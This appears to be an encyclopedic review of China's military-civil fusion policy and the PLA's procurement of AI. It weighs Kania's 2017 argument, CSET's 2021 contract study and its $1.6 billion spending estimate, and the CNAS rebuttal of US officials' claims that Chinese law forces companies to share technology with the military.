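# Military-civil fusion and the Chinese military's role in AI: Kania, CSET and their critics

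## What military-civil fusion is and how China's military buys technology

Military-civil fusion (MCF; in Chinese 军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese government's policy of linking the country's civilian and defence economies so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. Some translators write "civil-military fusion" or "civil-military integration" instead. Weinstein (2021), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, says that under the policy a new technology should advance the economy and the armed forces at the same time. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party. Besides weapons, the policy covers data, finance, emergency response and preparations for mobilising the country in a war.

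English-language research on the subject comes largely from a small group of analysts who read Chinese policy papers and contract records. Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military strategy, argued in 2017 that the PLA would draw on civilian AI, and has since also criticised inflated accounts of fusion. Kania has been an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, where Weinstein worked, collects PLA procurement records and published its first large study of the PLA's AI purchases in 2021.

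### From defence conversion to fusion

The idea of military-civil fusion is older than the term. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping introduced civil-military integration (*junmin jiehe*), which encouraged arms factories with spare capacity to make civilian goods. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) recounts that ordnance plants assembled motorcycles, while missile plants assembled refrigerators and television sets. By the mid-1990s former weapons factories were producing 70% of China's taxis, about 65% of its motorcycles and a fifth of its cameras.

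In those years, technology that moved between the sectors mostly went from the military to the civilian one, which is called "spin-off" (*junzhuanmin*) in English. Very little moved the other way. For example, aircraft makers acquired advanced machine tools for airliner work, but end-user restrictions kept the tools out of military production.

Around the mid-1990s, planners began to want technology to move the other way, from civilian industry into weapons, or "spin-on" (*mincanjun*). The defence industry's five-year plan for 2001–05 made this explicit policy. Shipbuilding gained most visibly, because yards that had modernised for commercial customers also built the navy's ships. Hu Jintao, then the Party's general secretary, was reportedly the first to use the word "fusion", at the 2007 Party Congress.

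Xi Jinping made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015. According to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), Deng wanted defence enterprises to help the civilian economy, while Xi wants the PLA to be able to draw on that whole economy and wants civilian firms to compete with the old defence conglomerates for military orders. The policy now emphasises this military use of civilian technology, known as spin-on, but spin-off from the military to civilian users continues. In 2017 the office that manages defence patents declassified 2,346 of them for civilian use.

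In 2017 the Party created a Central Commission for the Development of Military-Civil Fusion, with Xi as its director, and the provinces then formed their own commissions. That October the Party Congress added fusion to the Party's charter as one of seven national strategies. A formal Strategy Outline followed in 2018, but the leadership has never released it in full, and Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, found it difficult to tell how well the many bodies involved coordinate with one another. Spending is also hard to estimate. CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), which Kania wrote with Lorand Laskai, puts the anticipated total of more than 35 investment funds at 447 billion yuan ($68.5 billion), but some funds do not spend all they raise and may announce more than they raise.

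The term appears much less often in government documents after 2019. The premier's annual work report had included it since 2014 but omitted it in 2020, as Ho noted at the time in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?* It is also absent from the outlines of the Five-Year Plans of March 2021 and March 2026. Liza Tobin, who was director for China on the US National Security Council from 2019 to 2021, credits American pressure. "We made it radioactive," she told The Wire China in *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024). Tobin had a part in that policy and may overrate its effect. McFaul and colleagues call the reasons for the decline unclear.

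There is better evidence that the aims survived. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in The Diplomat in 2026, points out that fusion stayed in the Party charter when it was revised in 2022 and that provincial commissions, including Shandong's, have kept working. A laboratory shared by the navy's submarine academy and a civilian institute in Qingdao dropped "MCF" from its name but continued its research. This evidence doesn't show how much the commissions achieve.

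The 2026 plan also proposes better "green channels" to speed civilian technology into military use, according to Jamestown Foundation's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. Officials now prefer the phrase "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". MP-IDSA's *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from an Indian defence institute, presents this as the successor to fusion, while Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Struggles to Keep Military Construction Reform on Course at Two Sessions* treats it as another name for the same strategy. The second reading seems closer to the truth, because Xi used almost the same words in 2017, at the congress that put fusion into the charter.

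### Who supplies the PLA

State-owned enterprises (SOEs), mainly the large defence conglomerates, have historically won the overwhelming majority of military contracts. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) makes radars, command systems and software for drone swarms. It has dozens of semi-autonomous research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC) builds missiles and, through a subsidiary, the Rainbow series of combat drones. Other conglomerates specialise in ships, aircraft or land weapons.

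A good part of the research comes from universities and state institutes. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the Seven Sons of National Defense, a group of universities with long and close ties to the defence industry that includes Beihang University in Beijing and the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is a national network of research institutes whose work looks largely civilian but sometimes has military uses. Its Institute of Automation, for instance, studies computer vision and robotics and holds patents on drone clustering and air-combat algorithms. Universities outside the defence system also bid for PLA work.

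Private firms make up the rest, but they are hard to identify because Chinese corporate ownership is opaque. In their 2025 study, McFaul and colleagues call any company that does not itself report state ownership a "nontraditional vendor" (NTV). Meeting this definition does not prove that a company is privately owned, and they expect many NTVs to have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The speech-technology company iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in a subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, in 2021. The subsidiary counts as an NTV, even though iFlytek executives were the ultimate beneficiaries of the new ownership.

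### Licences

Before a private firm can develop or build weapons for the PLA, it has to pass several reviews. Chinese officials describe four of them in CSET's *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises*, a translated policy document:

- a secrecy review, of whether the firm can protect classified information
- certification of its quality-control system
- a licence to research and produce weapons and equipment
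- a qualification review of the firm as a contractor for military equipment

In October 2017 the PLA's Equipment Development Department, which oversees arms procurement, merged two of the four qualifications, which saved applicants about six months. The wait can still be long. Weinstein reports that some Chinese experts complain that a firm must maintain its secrecy qualification for three years before it can apply for the others, and that this makes entry difficult for most young companies.

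The production licence does not cover everything the PLA buys. Under the *Measures for the Implementation of Weaponry Research and Production Licensing* (2010), a firm needs a licence, which lasts five years, to work on any item in an official catalogue. Basic and theoretical research is exempt, and the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (the body that commands the PLA) can approve other exceptions. A company that sells the PLA an ordinary commercial product may therefore need no weapons licence, so counts of licensed firms understate the number of private suppliers. This applies to a state think tank's 2019 report that more than 2,300 private enterprises held contractor qualifications, up from about 500 in 2013.

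Foreign investment is a separate obstacle. As of 2021, companies with foreign investors, including those from Hong Kong and Macau, could not obtain the necessary licences. The CNAS brief notes that this was prohibitive for many of China's leading technology companies. Officials could make exceptions for firms they especially valued but seemed reluctant to. The security company Qihoo 360 gave up its American stock listing and relisted in China, apparently to demonstrate its loyalty.

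The government has continued to loosen the general rules for private contractors. Grevatt's *China launches 'deregulation trial' for private sector defence contractors* describes the most recent change as a further reform under the 2021–25 plan.

### From solicitation to award notice

An open purchase begins with a bid solicitation, in which a PLA buyer describes what it wants. The Equipment Development Department has run a website for these notices since 2015. Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post that in April 2017 the department released information on more than 2,000 projects and invited private companies to take part in work worth an estimated 6 billion yuan ($870 million).

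The buyer may hire an outside agency to handle the tender. Separate secrecy rules apply to these agencies, and in 2024 the PLA disqualified one for forwarding information by email and WeChat and keeping confidential documents on unprotected computers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's military disqualifies procurement company for 'serious risks' of leaked secrets*.

Firms then submit bids, the buyer chooses, and an award notice records the result. A typical notice names the winner and what the buyer purchased, lists no more than the three most competitive bidders, and often gives a price. Just over a quarter of the AI-related notices that McFaul and colleagues gathered for 2023 and 2024 gave no price. Solicitations describe the technology in more detail, so researchers use them to learn what the PLA wants and use award notices to learn who sells it.

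All of this concerns the open part of the market. Classified procurement documents are not public, and the PLA also buys through invitation-only and sole-source contracts that outsiders cannot see. A firm that performs well on a public tender can gain access to this closed market, where margins may be better than in civilian sales. Its public record might then include a few small early contracts but none of the larger ones that followed.

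Some buying starts outside the ordinary tender system. In 2017 the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm set up a "rapid response" group in Shenzhen to adapt commercial technology on short deadlines, probably modeled on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. Since 2016 the PLA's ground forces have held a contest for unmanned vehicles in which private companies compete alongside state-owned enterprises and research institutes.

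### Intelligentization and the AI plan of 2017

Much of what the PLA now seeks from civilian technologists is for "intelligentization" (智能化), its term for building AI into weapons, intelligence, command and logistics. The term follows "informationization", the earlier effort to get more data to commanders by connecting forces through better sensors, communications and command networks. Under intelligentization, software would also do part of the work of interpreting that data, choosing targets and steering vehicles.

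The civilian counterpart is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council issued in July 2017 with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by Kania and other translators, lists national defence alongside medicine, cities and agriculture among the fields where AI should be in wide use by 2025. The plan addresses fusion under its "Open-Source and Open" principle, which calls for "two-way conversion and application for military and civilian scientific and technological achievements" and for the two sectors to build and share resources for innovation.

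Besides calling for civilian results to reach the military, the State Council's plan includes a "Market-Dominant" principle. It gives companies the leading role in choosing technical approaches and developing product standards, and leaves the government to plan, support and regulate. The translators describe the whole document as aspirational, and these passages are broad principles that don't order any particular firm to do anything.

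### Access, participation and direction

People who argue about fusion often have different claims in mind. *Access* means that the military can obtain civilian AI, whether by buying, copying or downloading it. *Participation* means that civilian firms work for the military. *Direction* means that the state or the military decides what civilian firms develop. Evidence for one claim can be weak evidence for another. An award notice is good evidence of participation, since it names a supplier that took a military order, but it doesn't show whether the military influenced the rest of that supplier's research.

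Lanhe, an invented company, builds a model that turns speech into text to sell to hospitals for their call centres, and posts a version online for anyone to use. An army research institute downloads the model and adapts it to transcribe intercepted radio traffic. The military now has access to Lanhe's AI, but it does not direct Lanhe, because no official told the company to work on speech and its next product will depend on what hospitals ask for. Lanhe is not a participant either, because it has sold the army nothing. If it later won a tender to adapt the model itself, it would become a participant, but the army would still not be setting its research agenda, at least until military orders grew large enough for Lanhe to start planning around them.

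## The case that the military gains from civilian AI: Kania in 2017 and CSET in 2021

The two best-known works on what the PLA stands to gain from civilian AI use different kinds of evidence. Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) drew mainly on what Chinese officers, officials and engineers had written about their plans. In 2021, researchers at CSET counted what the PLA and state defence companies had bought.

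### Kania's argument

Kania reasons in four steps:

1. Private companies now lead innovation in AI.
2. The technology is dual-use, so much of what these companies build for civilian customers could also serve an army.
3. The Chinese leadership has created plans and institutions to move civilian advances into military hands.
4. The PLA may therefore be able to exploit private-sector AI more fully than the US military can, which would give it a structural advantage.

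Kania supports her claim that companies lead by citing the record of Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and start-ups such as iFlytek and SenseTime, a computer-vision company. Baidu headed the national engineering laboratory for deep learning that opened in March 2017, with Tsinghua and Beihang universities among its partners.

Some civilian AI has obvious military uses. Machine translation can help intelligence analysts as well as tourists, and the software that steers a driverless car could steer an army vehicle. Engineers could adapt face-recognition methods to find targets in aerial images. Kania warns that other algorithms would be harder to adapt for military use, because the PLA would have to retrain them on military data that it might struggle to collect and share.

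Kania points to the fusion commission and the AI plan of 2017, and to less familiar bodies inside the military. The Central Military Commission had its own Science and Technology Commission and a new committee to guide research, and she compares their intended role to that of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. In August 2017 the Science and Technology Commission and the civilian science ministry issued a five-year plan for fusion.

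The claim of a structural advantage depends on a comparison with the United States. The Pentagon had to persuade technology companies to work with it, and some did not want to. DeepMind, a British AI laboratory, reportedly insisted on a ban on military and government use of its research when Google bought it. Even willing suppliers could wait a long time for an American contract. Kania thought that China's formal institutions could produce closer collaboration. But this argument compares American practice with Chinese plans. Most of the Chinese bodies were only months old in late 2017 and had little record to examine, while the Pentagon's difficulties with Silicon Valley were already well known.

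Kania also mentions in a footnote that companies may influence the state. Baidu's chief executive, Li Yanhong, was calling for a national "China Brain" project by 2015, and Kania suggests that later government policy may partly reflect such lobbying.

### Her examples

iFlytek is the most prominent private company among them. In 2014 it received a licence to research and produce weapons and equipment, valid until 2019. It was also "apparently" working with the PLA on a module to recognise and synthesise speech, which could help process intelligence. The licence is good evidence that iFlytek had qualified for military work. The evidence for the module is thinner, since it comes from a document on a web page that had gone offline by the time Kania published. Another language company, YaTrans, had supplied machine translation to the Ministry of State Security and a PLA military region, according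 to its own website.

Hikvision, which makes surveillance cameras, fits the argument less well. The PLA's former arms-procurement department used Hikvision's video system to record and analyse training exercises. But Kania notes that a research institute of CETC, a state defence group, owned Hikvision. The case is therefore an example of a state group selling the PLA a commercial product, and offers little evidence on whether private companies cooperate.

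Li Deyi chaired the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and had a post at Tsinghua University, with academic work that included self-driving cars. Li was also a major general and had been deputy director of the military institute that helped to develop the PLA's integrated command platform. A scholar in such a position can carry ideas into the military without any company making a sale or receiving an order, so the example is more relevant to the military's access to civilian AI than to companies' participation in military work.

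Kania also describes joint laboratories. iFlytek and the Harbin Institute of Technology founded one in 2014 to work on language understanding. In late 2016 North China University of Technology and a private company, Zhongbo Longhui, set up an institute for "intelligent equipment" with support from navy, army and Rocket Force organisations. Tsinghua announced plans for a fusion laboratory in 2017. Several of these were so new that Kania could report their aims but not their results. A more tangible example came in November 2016, when CETC, Tsinghua and the private company Poisson Technology revealed a swarm of 67 small drones that coordinated their own flight.

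These cases show that some civilian companies and universities were working for the PLA by 2017. Kania collected examples of cooperation and had no list of suppliers to count from, so the cases don't show how common this work was.

### What she could not establish

Kania worked from publicly available Chinese-language press reports, government plans, patents, technical papers, and articles by military and civilian scholars. These sources are a good guide to what the PLA hopes to do, but not to how well its systems work. She writes that she could not judge the sophistication of reported advances without more technical detail, and she calls the analysis "necessarily somewhat speculative".

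Kania is similarly cautious about fusion, writing that it would let the PLA benefit from private AI "if successful". Considerable obstacles might remain, because the PLA had tended to buy from the established defence industry and private companies had trouble meeting military standards. Companies also "may not always be eager to cooperate". Kania still expected the state to make progress through its many policy instruments, but listed the main obstacles to transfer among the questions for future research. Readers who cite *Battlefield Singularity* as proof that the PLA can use whatever Chinese companies invent leave out most of these conditions.

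The "singularity" of the title, an idea from Chinese military writing, is the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds to follow, so commanders can no longer take part in each decision and only supervise machines that do. Kania attributes the idea to "certain PLA thinkers", though in her notes she cites only one article for it, published in March 2016 by Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College. She doubted that the PLA would soon move to full autonomy, partly because its commanders prefer to keep control at the top. In 2021 Kania wrote that PLA authors use "intelligentization" somewhat inconsistently and that her understanding of the term had evolved since early 2017.

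### From 66,207 records to 343 contracts

In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) set out to study the technology the PLA already had rather than its aspirations. They started with 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Many were requests and inquiries, a type of document that CSET researchers later studied in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The 2021 study concentrated on the 21,086 notices that announced an equipment award. Of these, 18,354 were public. The rest were marked confidential or secret and gave little more than a title.

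The public awards ranged from toilet seats to combat drones. To find the AI contracts, the team searched the titles for 14 terms, including "intelligent", "unmanned", "algorithm", "prediction" and "learning", and got 523 matches. They read the matches and removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as contracts for automatic drilling equipment or for military education, which the term "learning" had picked up. This left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public awards.

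The team defined AI broadly enough to include off-the-shelf drones, "intelligent" weather monitoring and "intelligent" power distribution, and they acknowledge that the notices rarely make clear whether a product uses machine learning. If AI is taken to mean machine learning, the 343 contracts probably include many false positives. The search would also miss any AI contract with none of the 14 terms in its title. The published figures don't show which error is larger.

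Fedasiuk and colleagues use "PLA contracts" for purchases by state defence companies as well as by the armed forces. CASC, the missile and space conglomerate, placed 82 of the 343 AI contracts through its subsidiaries, more than any branch of the military. The Strategic Support Force placed 65, the Ground Force 58 and the Navy 51. The Strategic Support Force then handled space, cyber and information warfare. All five service branches together placed 188. AI made up 5% of the branches' public awards but only about 1% of other buyers'.

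A small company that sells a sensor to a CASC institute is part of the defence supply chain, but it may never have dealt with the PLA directly. The team could not identify the end user in 111 of the 343 cases.

### What the contracts were for

The researchers sorted the contracts into seven uses and a remainder. They checked their sorting with Elicit, an AI research assistant, whose labels at first matched theirs in only half of the cases. After one of them reviewed the mismatches and changed some labels, the share that matched rose to 62%. They kept their own labels where the two still differed, so the categories are approximate.

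| Use | Contracts | Share | An example from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and autonomous vehicles | 121 | 35% | Drone-swarm targets for the Ground Force, about $900,000 |
| Intelligence and surveillance | 63 | 18% | Software to process text in several languages |
| Predictive maintenance and logistics | 38 | 11% | "Intelligent" packaging for bullets |
| Information and electronic warfare | 29 | 8% | A system to cluster online public opinion |
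| Simulation and training | 22 | 6% | A simulation service for the Naval Aviation University |
| Command and control | 15 | 4% | A decision model for battalion and company commanders |
| Automated target recognition | 14 | 4% | Deep-learning detection of targets at sea |
| Other | 41 | 12% | Work on an accelerator card for a computer |

Much of this is support work that a civilian airline or shipping company might also pay for. The command category is surprisingly small, given how much Kania had emphasized the PLA's interest in AI for commanders' decisions. Fedasiuk and colleagues think the most important command projects are secret. That is plausible, but the category would also be small if officers wrote about command software more than they bought it.

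Under one of the 15 command contracts, the Ground Force hired 4Paradigm, one of China's largest suppliers of AI to businesses, for the decision model for battalion- and company-level units and for software that teams people with machines. This is among the clearest cases of a prominent civilian company working for the military.

The study's conclusion wrongly describes information operations and control of the electromagnetic spectrum as the most common purpose of the contracts. Its own count was 29 contracts for information and electronic warfare and 121 for vehicles.

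### The estimate of $1.6 billion a year

The most widely repeated figure is CSET's estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which CSET presents as a minimum. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion, and in 2017, the last year with detailed data, 41% of the budget went to equipment. If that share still held, equipment cost about $86 billion. AI accounted for 343 of 18,354 public awards, or 1.9%, and applying that percentage to the equipment total gives $1.6 billion.

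This works only if AI's share of contracts by number equals its share by value. Suppose a navy signs 100 contracts in a year, 98 for ship equipment at $10 million each and two for AI at $240,000 each. AI then makes up 2% of the contracts but about 0.05% of the money. The $240,000 figure is the actual average for the 205 AI contracts that listed a price, and the most expensive cost $3 million. An equipment budget also has to pay for warships and fighter aircraft.

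The prices the team could see add up to $49 million. (A note in the study gives the same sum as 3.5 billion yuan, apparently a slip for about 350 million.) If the contracts without a price cost the same on average, all 343 come to about $82 million over eight months, or roughly $120 million a year. More than nine-tenths of the $1.6 billion is therefore extrapolation. The estimate also depends on the choice of buyers, since the same method gives $4.3 billion with the service branches' 5% in place of 1.9%.

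Fedasiuk and colleagues think the true sum is higher than their estimate because the most expensive AI programmes are probably classified and because much of the money for such a young technology goes to research and development, which purchases of finished equipment don't capture. Both are good reasons to expect spending well above $120 million. But $1.6 billion is not a minimum, because the assumption about value could overstate spending by more than the missing programmes add. The firm minimum is the $49 million in listed prices, and even that includes orders from CASC and other state companies.

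For an upper limit, the team used an earlier CSET estimate that China spent no more than about $2.7 billion on defence-related AI research in 2018, and possibly much less. The lower figure covers equipment rather than research, so the two don't form a single range. The team nevertheless used them together to conclude that Chinese and American military spending on AI was roughly equal. Fedasiuk wrote in *China invests in artificial intelligence to counter US Joint Warfighting Concept* that both countries were spending "in the low billions of dollars each year". The South China Morning Post, in an article that CSET lists among its press coverage, reported that China could be investing more than the United States.

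The American figures give less support to that reading. The Pentagon spent an estimated $800 million to $1.3 billion on AI in 2020, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion on unmanned and autonomous systems. The Chinese count includes drones, so the fairer comparison is with the American total of $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. China's $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion looks somewhat lower, but the Chinese estimate is too rough to show which country spent more.

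### Who the suppliers were

The supplier data are more reliable because they come from names on award notices. Of the 343 contracts, 331 identified a winner, and Fedasiuk and colleagues counted 273 different suppliers. They classed 166 as private companies. Most of the others were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises (about a quarter of all suppliers) or universities (9%).

The study's text says these 166 companies won 61% of the AI contracts. But 166 is 61% of the 273 suppliers, and the chart beside the text presents the figure as a share of suppliers. The study gives no separate figure for the private share of contracts or money.

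About two-thirds of the private companies (108) were founded in 2010 or later, and 63 in 2015 or later. Most had fewer than 50 employees and less than $1 million in registered capital. CSET's summary overstates this result by describing most suppliers as private technology companies founded after 2010. The 108 companies were only 40% of the 273 suppliers.

"Private" here means the researchers found no sign that the state, a university or a state institute held a majority stake. They looked at company websites, job advertisements and Chinese business databases, which might not reveal a minority stake or a hidden owner.

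A count of suppliers also gives a start-up with one small order the same weight as CETC. Most suppliers won a single contract, and none won more than four. Of the 11 that won three or four, six were universities, including Beihang and three other members of the Seven Sons. So the records show that many small private companies had won contracts, but not that they had displaced the older defence suppliers.

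### Foreign technology and American restrictions

Only 22 of the 273 suppliers, or 8%, appeared on the American lists that the team checked. These were the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, a Treasury list that restricts investment, and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts sales of American technology to listed companies. The number is low partly because the suppliers were so new and small.

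Some suppliers dealt mainly in foreign goods. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which was on none of the lists, won a contract in August 2020 to supply intelligent sensor equipment to CASC. A business directory described it as a distributor of imported instruments from American and Japanese manufacturers. Other suppliers built foreign parts into their own products. Nanjing Glaucus-Tech, which sold the Strategic Support Force its multilingual text system, used Nvidia processors. Fedasiuk saw this dependence on American-designed chips as one of the two main weaknesses in the PLA's plans for AI. China's civilian companies thus also gave the PLA a route to foreign technology in 2020.

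### How much credit fusion deserves

Fedasiuk and colleagues also say that military-civil fusion is speeding up the PLA's adoption of AI. As evidence, they note that some suppliers called themselves "military-civil fusion enterprises", that many had received equipment, staff, information or capital directly or indirectly from the state, and that 24 belonged to a state-backed AI industry alliance. They describe the typical private supplier as having founders from an elite university and an office in an innovation park run by a university or local officials, and as depending on orders from the police, the PLA and the defence conglomerates.

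This is good evidence of participation, and it suggests that the PLA has some influence over what companies dependent on its orders develop. It is weaker evidence that fusion policy caused the participation. The data cover eight months of one year, with no earlier period for comparison, so they can't show that private companies' share was rising. The 24 alliance members were only 9% of the suppliers, and a company might call itself a fusion enterprise just to attract customers or subsidies. The 2020 findings also can't be assumed to apply to later years. In award notices from 2023 and 2024, CSET found state-owned enterprises and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still in the lead.

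## The case that the reach of fusion is overstated

In 2019 and 2020 senior Trump administration officials described fusion as a legal duty already binding every company in China. Pence (2019), in *Mike Pence, US-China Affairs*, a lecture he gave as vice-president, said that private, state-owned and foreign companies there all had to share their technologies with the military "by law and presidential fiat". In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, told a Silicon Valley audience that Chinese companies and researchers had to do so "under penalty of law". The Washington Times (2020), reporting the speech, listed the supposed rules among Washington's main worries. The investor Peter Thiel had already written in the New York Times that a recent amendment to China's constitution required all research in the country to be shared with the PLA.

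If these claims were right, the military would have complete access to civilian AI, and counting contracts would be of little use. Officials also based policy on these claims. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 restricted visas for Chinese students and researchers from universities involved in fusion, which it defined as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". When the Commerce Department tried to ban TikTok, it called the app an active participant in fusion.

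Kania and Lorand Laskai answered in January 2021 with their CNAS brief, which sets out four "myths":

1. Fusion is a new initiative, unique to Xi Jinping.
2. Fusion gives China a clear and perhaps decisive military advantage over the United States.
3. Chinese law obliges companies to take part.
4. Nearly every Chinese enterprise already takes part, so almost any research collaboration with China ends up helping its military.

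The history that began with Deng refutes the first. The other three are harder to refute, and Kania and Laskai concede something to the other side on each. In Defense One (2021), they called the underlying concerns legitimate because Chinese companies had several times acquired sensitive technology and secretly passed it to the military. They objected that officials had confused this kind of transfer with fusion, which is mostly a reform of China's own defence economy.

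### What Chinese law requires

Thiel's claim appears to rest on an amendment to the Communist Party's charter, not the state constitution. The charter binds only Party members, and its list of national strategies places no obligations on companies.

Kania and Laskai also looked for a law that makes participation compulsory and found none. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, put a law to promote fusion on its agenda in March 2012. A draft existed by the autumn of 2018 but made little progress over the next two years, and Kania told a congressional commission in April 2023 that the effort still seemed stalled. Chinese experts complained about the legal gap. Rules that a PLA body issues locally, for instance, don't bind anyone outside its authority, and the law didn't settle for companies who owns the intellectual property when a technology passes between the civilian and defence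 sectors.

Kania and Laskai take the call for a new law as a sign that Beijing lacks the powers Pence and Pompeo attributed to it. That inference is weaker than the finding itself, because a fusion law might have dealt mainly with patents and coordination between ministries. In that case, we can learn little from the delay about whether the state can force a company to hand something over.

Several broader laws impose duties. The National Defense Law of 1997 sets legal consequences for anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". Article 11 of the National Security Law of 2015 obliges citizens and enterprises to safeguard national security, and Article 77 requires them to provide assistance. Commentators also often cite the Cybersecurity Law and the National Intelligence Law. Kania and Laskai accept that a court or ministry could stretch such articles to cover defence technology.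 But the articles don't explicitly require anyone to transfer it, and Kania and Laskai doubt that anyone could run a system of compulsory transfer on such vague wording.

So Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law as it stood, which gave the state a vague power to demand help but did not put companies under a standing obligation to share everything. How much this should reassure companies and foreign partners depends on what the state can do without a law.

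### Pressure without a law

Kania and Laskai concede that if the military or the government badly wants a technology that a company holds, it can use extralegal pressure to get it. A Chinese company has much less chance of refusing than an American one, which can go to court or to the newspapers, as Apple did when the FBI wanted help unlocking iPhones.

They argue that such pressure doesn't work on a large scale. A modern weapon has tens of thousands of components, and the American F-35 fighter has nearly 1,900 suppliers. Officials can seize one invention, but they can't threaten thousands of companies into years of inventive cooperation. Chinese policy has therefore relied more on incentives, such as investment funds, industrial parks, contests and easier access to contracts. Kania repeated the point in 2023, when she called coerced transfer "certainly feasible" but unlikely to be a systemic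 solution.

This seems right for fighter aircraft. It is less convincing for AI software, because an army that obtains a trained model can copy it and run it without the developer. The army would still need engineers and military data to adapt the model, and would need the developer again for the next version. But a single forced transfer could be worth much more in AI than in shipbuilding.

Kania and Laskai also describe companies that resisted official demands. When the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, asked the ride-hailing company Didi for user data, Didi hesitated, then supplied the data on paper, which made it much harder to use. Tencent and Alibaba initially refused to give the central bank customers' loan data for a credit-scoring scheme. Technology companies have also been slow to carry out censorship orders.

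These cases show that large Chinese companies can be slow to comply when an order threatens their business. None of them involved the military, though, and all date from 2020 or earlier. A company may be more willing to resist a civilian regulator over loan records than to refuse the PLA. Kania and Laskai don't treat the episodes as proof of autonomy, and they note that Xi has since placed more Party committees inside technology companies and tied favourable financing to Party goals.

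Kania and Laskai cite some more systematic evidence on compliance from a 2020 study of corporate governance by Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt. Lin and Milhaupt found that even state-owned enterprises did not all conform to Party orders, and that many conformed only symbolically. Among private companies, the best predictor of compliance was whether the board or chief executive had political connections. This suggests that the state's control varies a lot from company to company, which fits neither Pence's account nor the view that firms are independent of the state.

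### How many companies take part

Critics of the strong view most often quote a 2019 estimate by Chinese experts that 2% of the country's private high-tech enterprises did defence work, mainly in auxiliary roles. In 2010, Chinese scholars had put the share at less than 1%.

Kania and Laskai call the change marginal progress, but the share at least doubled. If the high-tech sector was also expanding, the number of companies in defence work grew faster than the share. To illustrate with invented numbers, if China had 10,000 private high-tech enterprises in 2010 and 30,000 in 2019, the number in defence work would have risen from fewer than 100 to 600. The two estimates therefore support both the claim that few companies take part and the claim that participation was growing quickly.

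The estimates are also hard to check. Kania and Laskai took them from secondary works (a 2020 study by Alex Stone and Peter Wood and a 2013 book edited by Tai Ming Cheung) and don't explain how the Chinese experts defined a high-tech enterprise or defence work. The 2% figure is best read as an informed guess about the whole sector. It can't show what share of the PLA's suppliers are private. Award notices, such as the 2,857 that McFaul and colleagues collected, help to answer that question.

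Like the estimates, licence counts suggest that fusion's reach is limited. Around 1,000 private companies were licensed to research and produce weapons at the start of 2016, only about 300 more than in 2010. A licence could cost up to 1 million yuan (about $141,000) and take several years to obtain, and most technology companies could earn more from civilian customers. The number of private companies with the broader contractor qualification grew faster, and state media put it at about 3,000. Neither count includes suppliers that need no licence.

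Kania raised a more basic objection to all these numbers in 2023, which was that a few important contributors can matter more than the total. The objection is especially strong for AI, because one supplier of a good language model could do more for the PLA than a hundred cable makers.

The 2021 brief also contains some evidence of military ties at large companies. Baidu had set up a joint laboratory with an institute of the state defence group CETC, reportedly to work on AI for command and control. Baidu and iFlytek helped to organise a contest in machine reading for military intelligence, under the direction of the PLA's Equipment Development Department. Huawei had worked on 5G with a university of the Strategic Support Force, and Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote fusion. Kania and Laskai regard these as "oblique indications" and warn that a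 lack of evidence does not prove that a company does no military work. They also think a visible military connection would hurt such companies abroad, which gives the companies as much reason to hide military work as to avoid it.

Several hundred Chinese universities, by contrast, receive military funding, teach military students, do defence research or run laboratories for it. Tsinghua does classified work. The fourth myth combines a claim about enterprises with a conclusion about research collaboration, and the 2% figure applies only to the claim about enterprises. An American laboratory with a Chinese university partner runs a much higher risk of military involvement than the company figures suggest, although Kania and Laskai say that many of these universities advertise their military work and are easy to identify.

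### The money behind fusion

The investment funds are the most visible sign of the state's commitment, but the $68.5 billion that Kania and Laskai cited for them is a sum of fundraising targets. Most Chinese government funds have to raise about two-thirds of their capital from non-government investors, so officials often announce the total they hope to reach. A province that announces a fund of 3 billion yuan may have only 1 billion.

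The money the funds do raise may also fail to reach new companies. Kania and Laskai say it is unclear whether some funds simply return money to the state-owned defence industry, and they mention reports of "turmoil and greed" in the management of others. If much of the money did return to that industry, the funds would strengthen the conglomerates that fusion was supposed to expose to competition.

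In 2023 Kania gave a figure of tens of billions of yuan, or several billion dollars, for about 2016 to 2020, much lower than the earlier total of 447 billion yuan. One fund launched in 2016 reportedly had 30.2 billion yuan in its first round alone, so the lower figure leaves little for the other funds. Neither figure measures what the funds spent, let alone what they spent on AI.

Comparing the Chinese funds with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, can also mislead. The unit's 2019 budget of $44 million was tiny beside those funds, but the unit accounts for only a small part of the Pentagon's spending on new technology. Estimates of the Pentagon's AI spending for 2020 start at $800 million.

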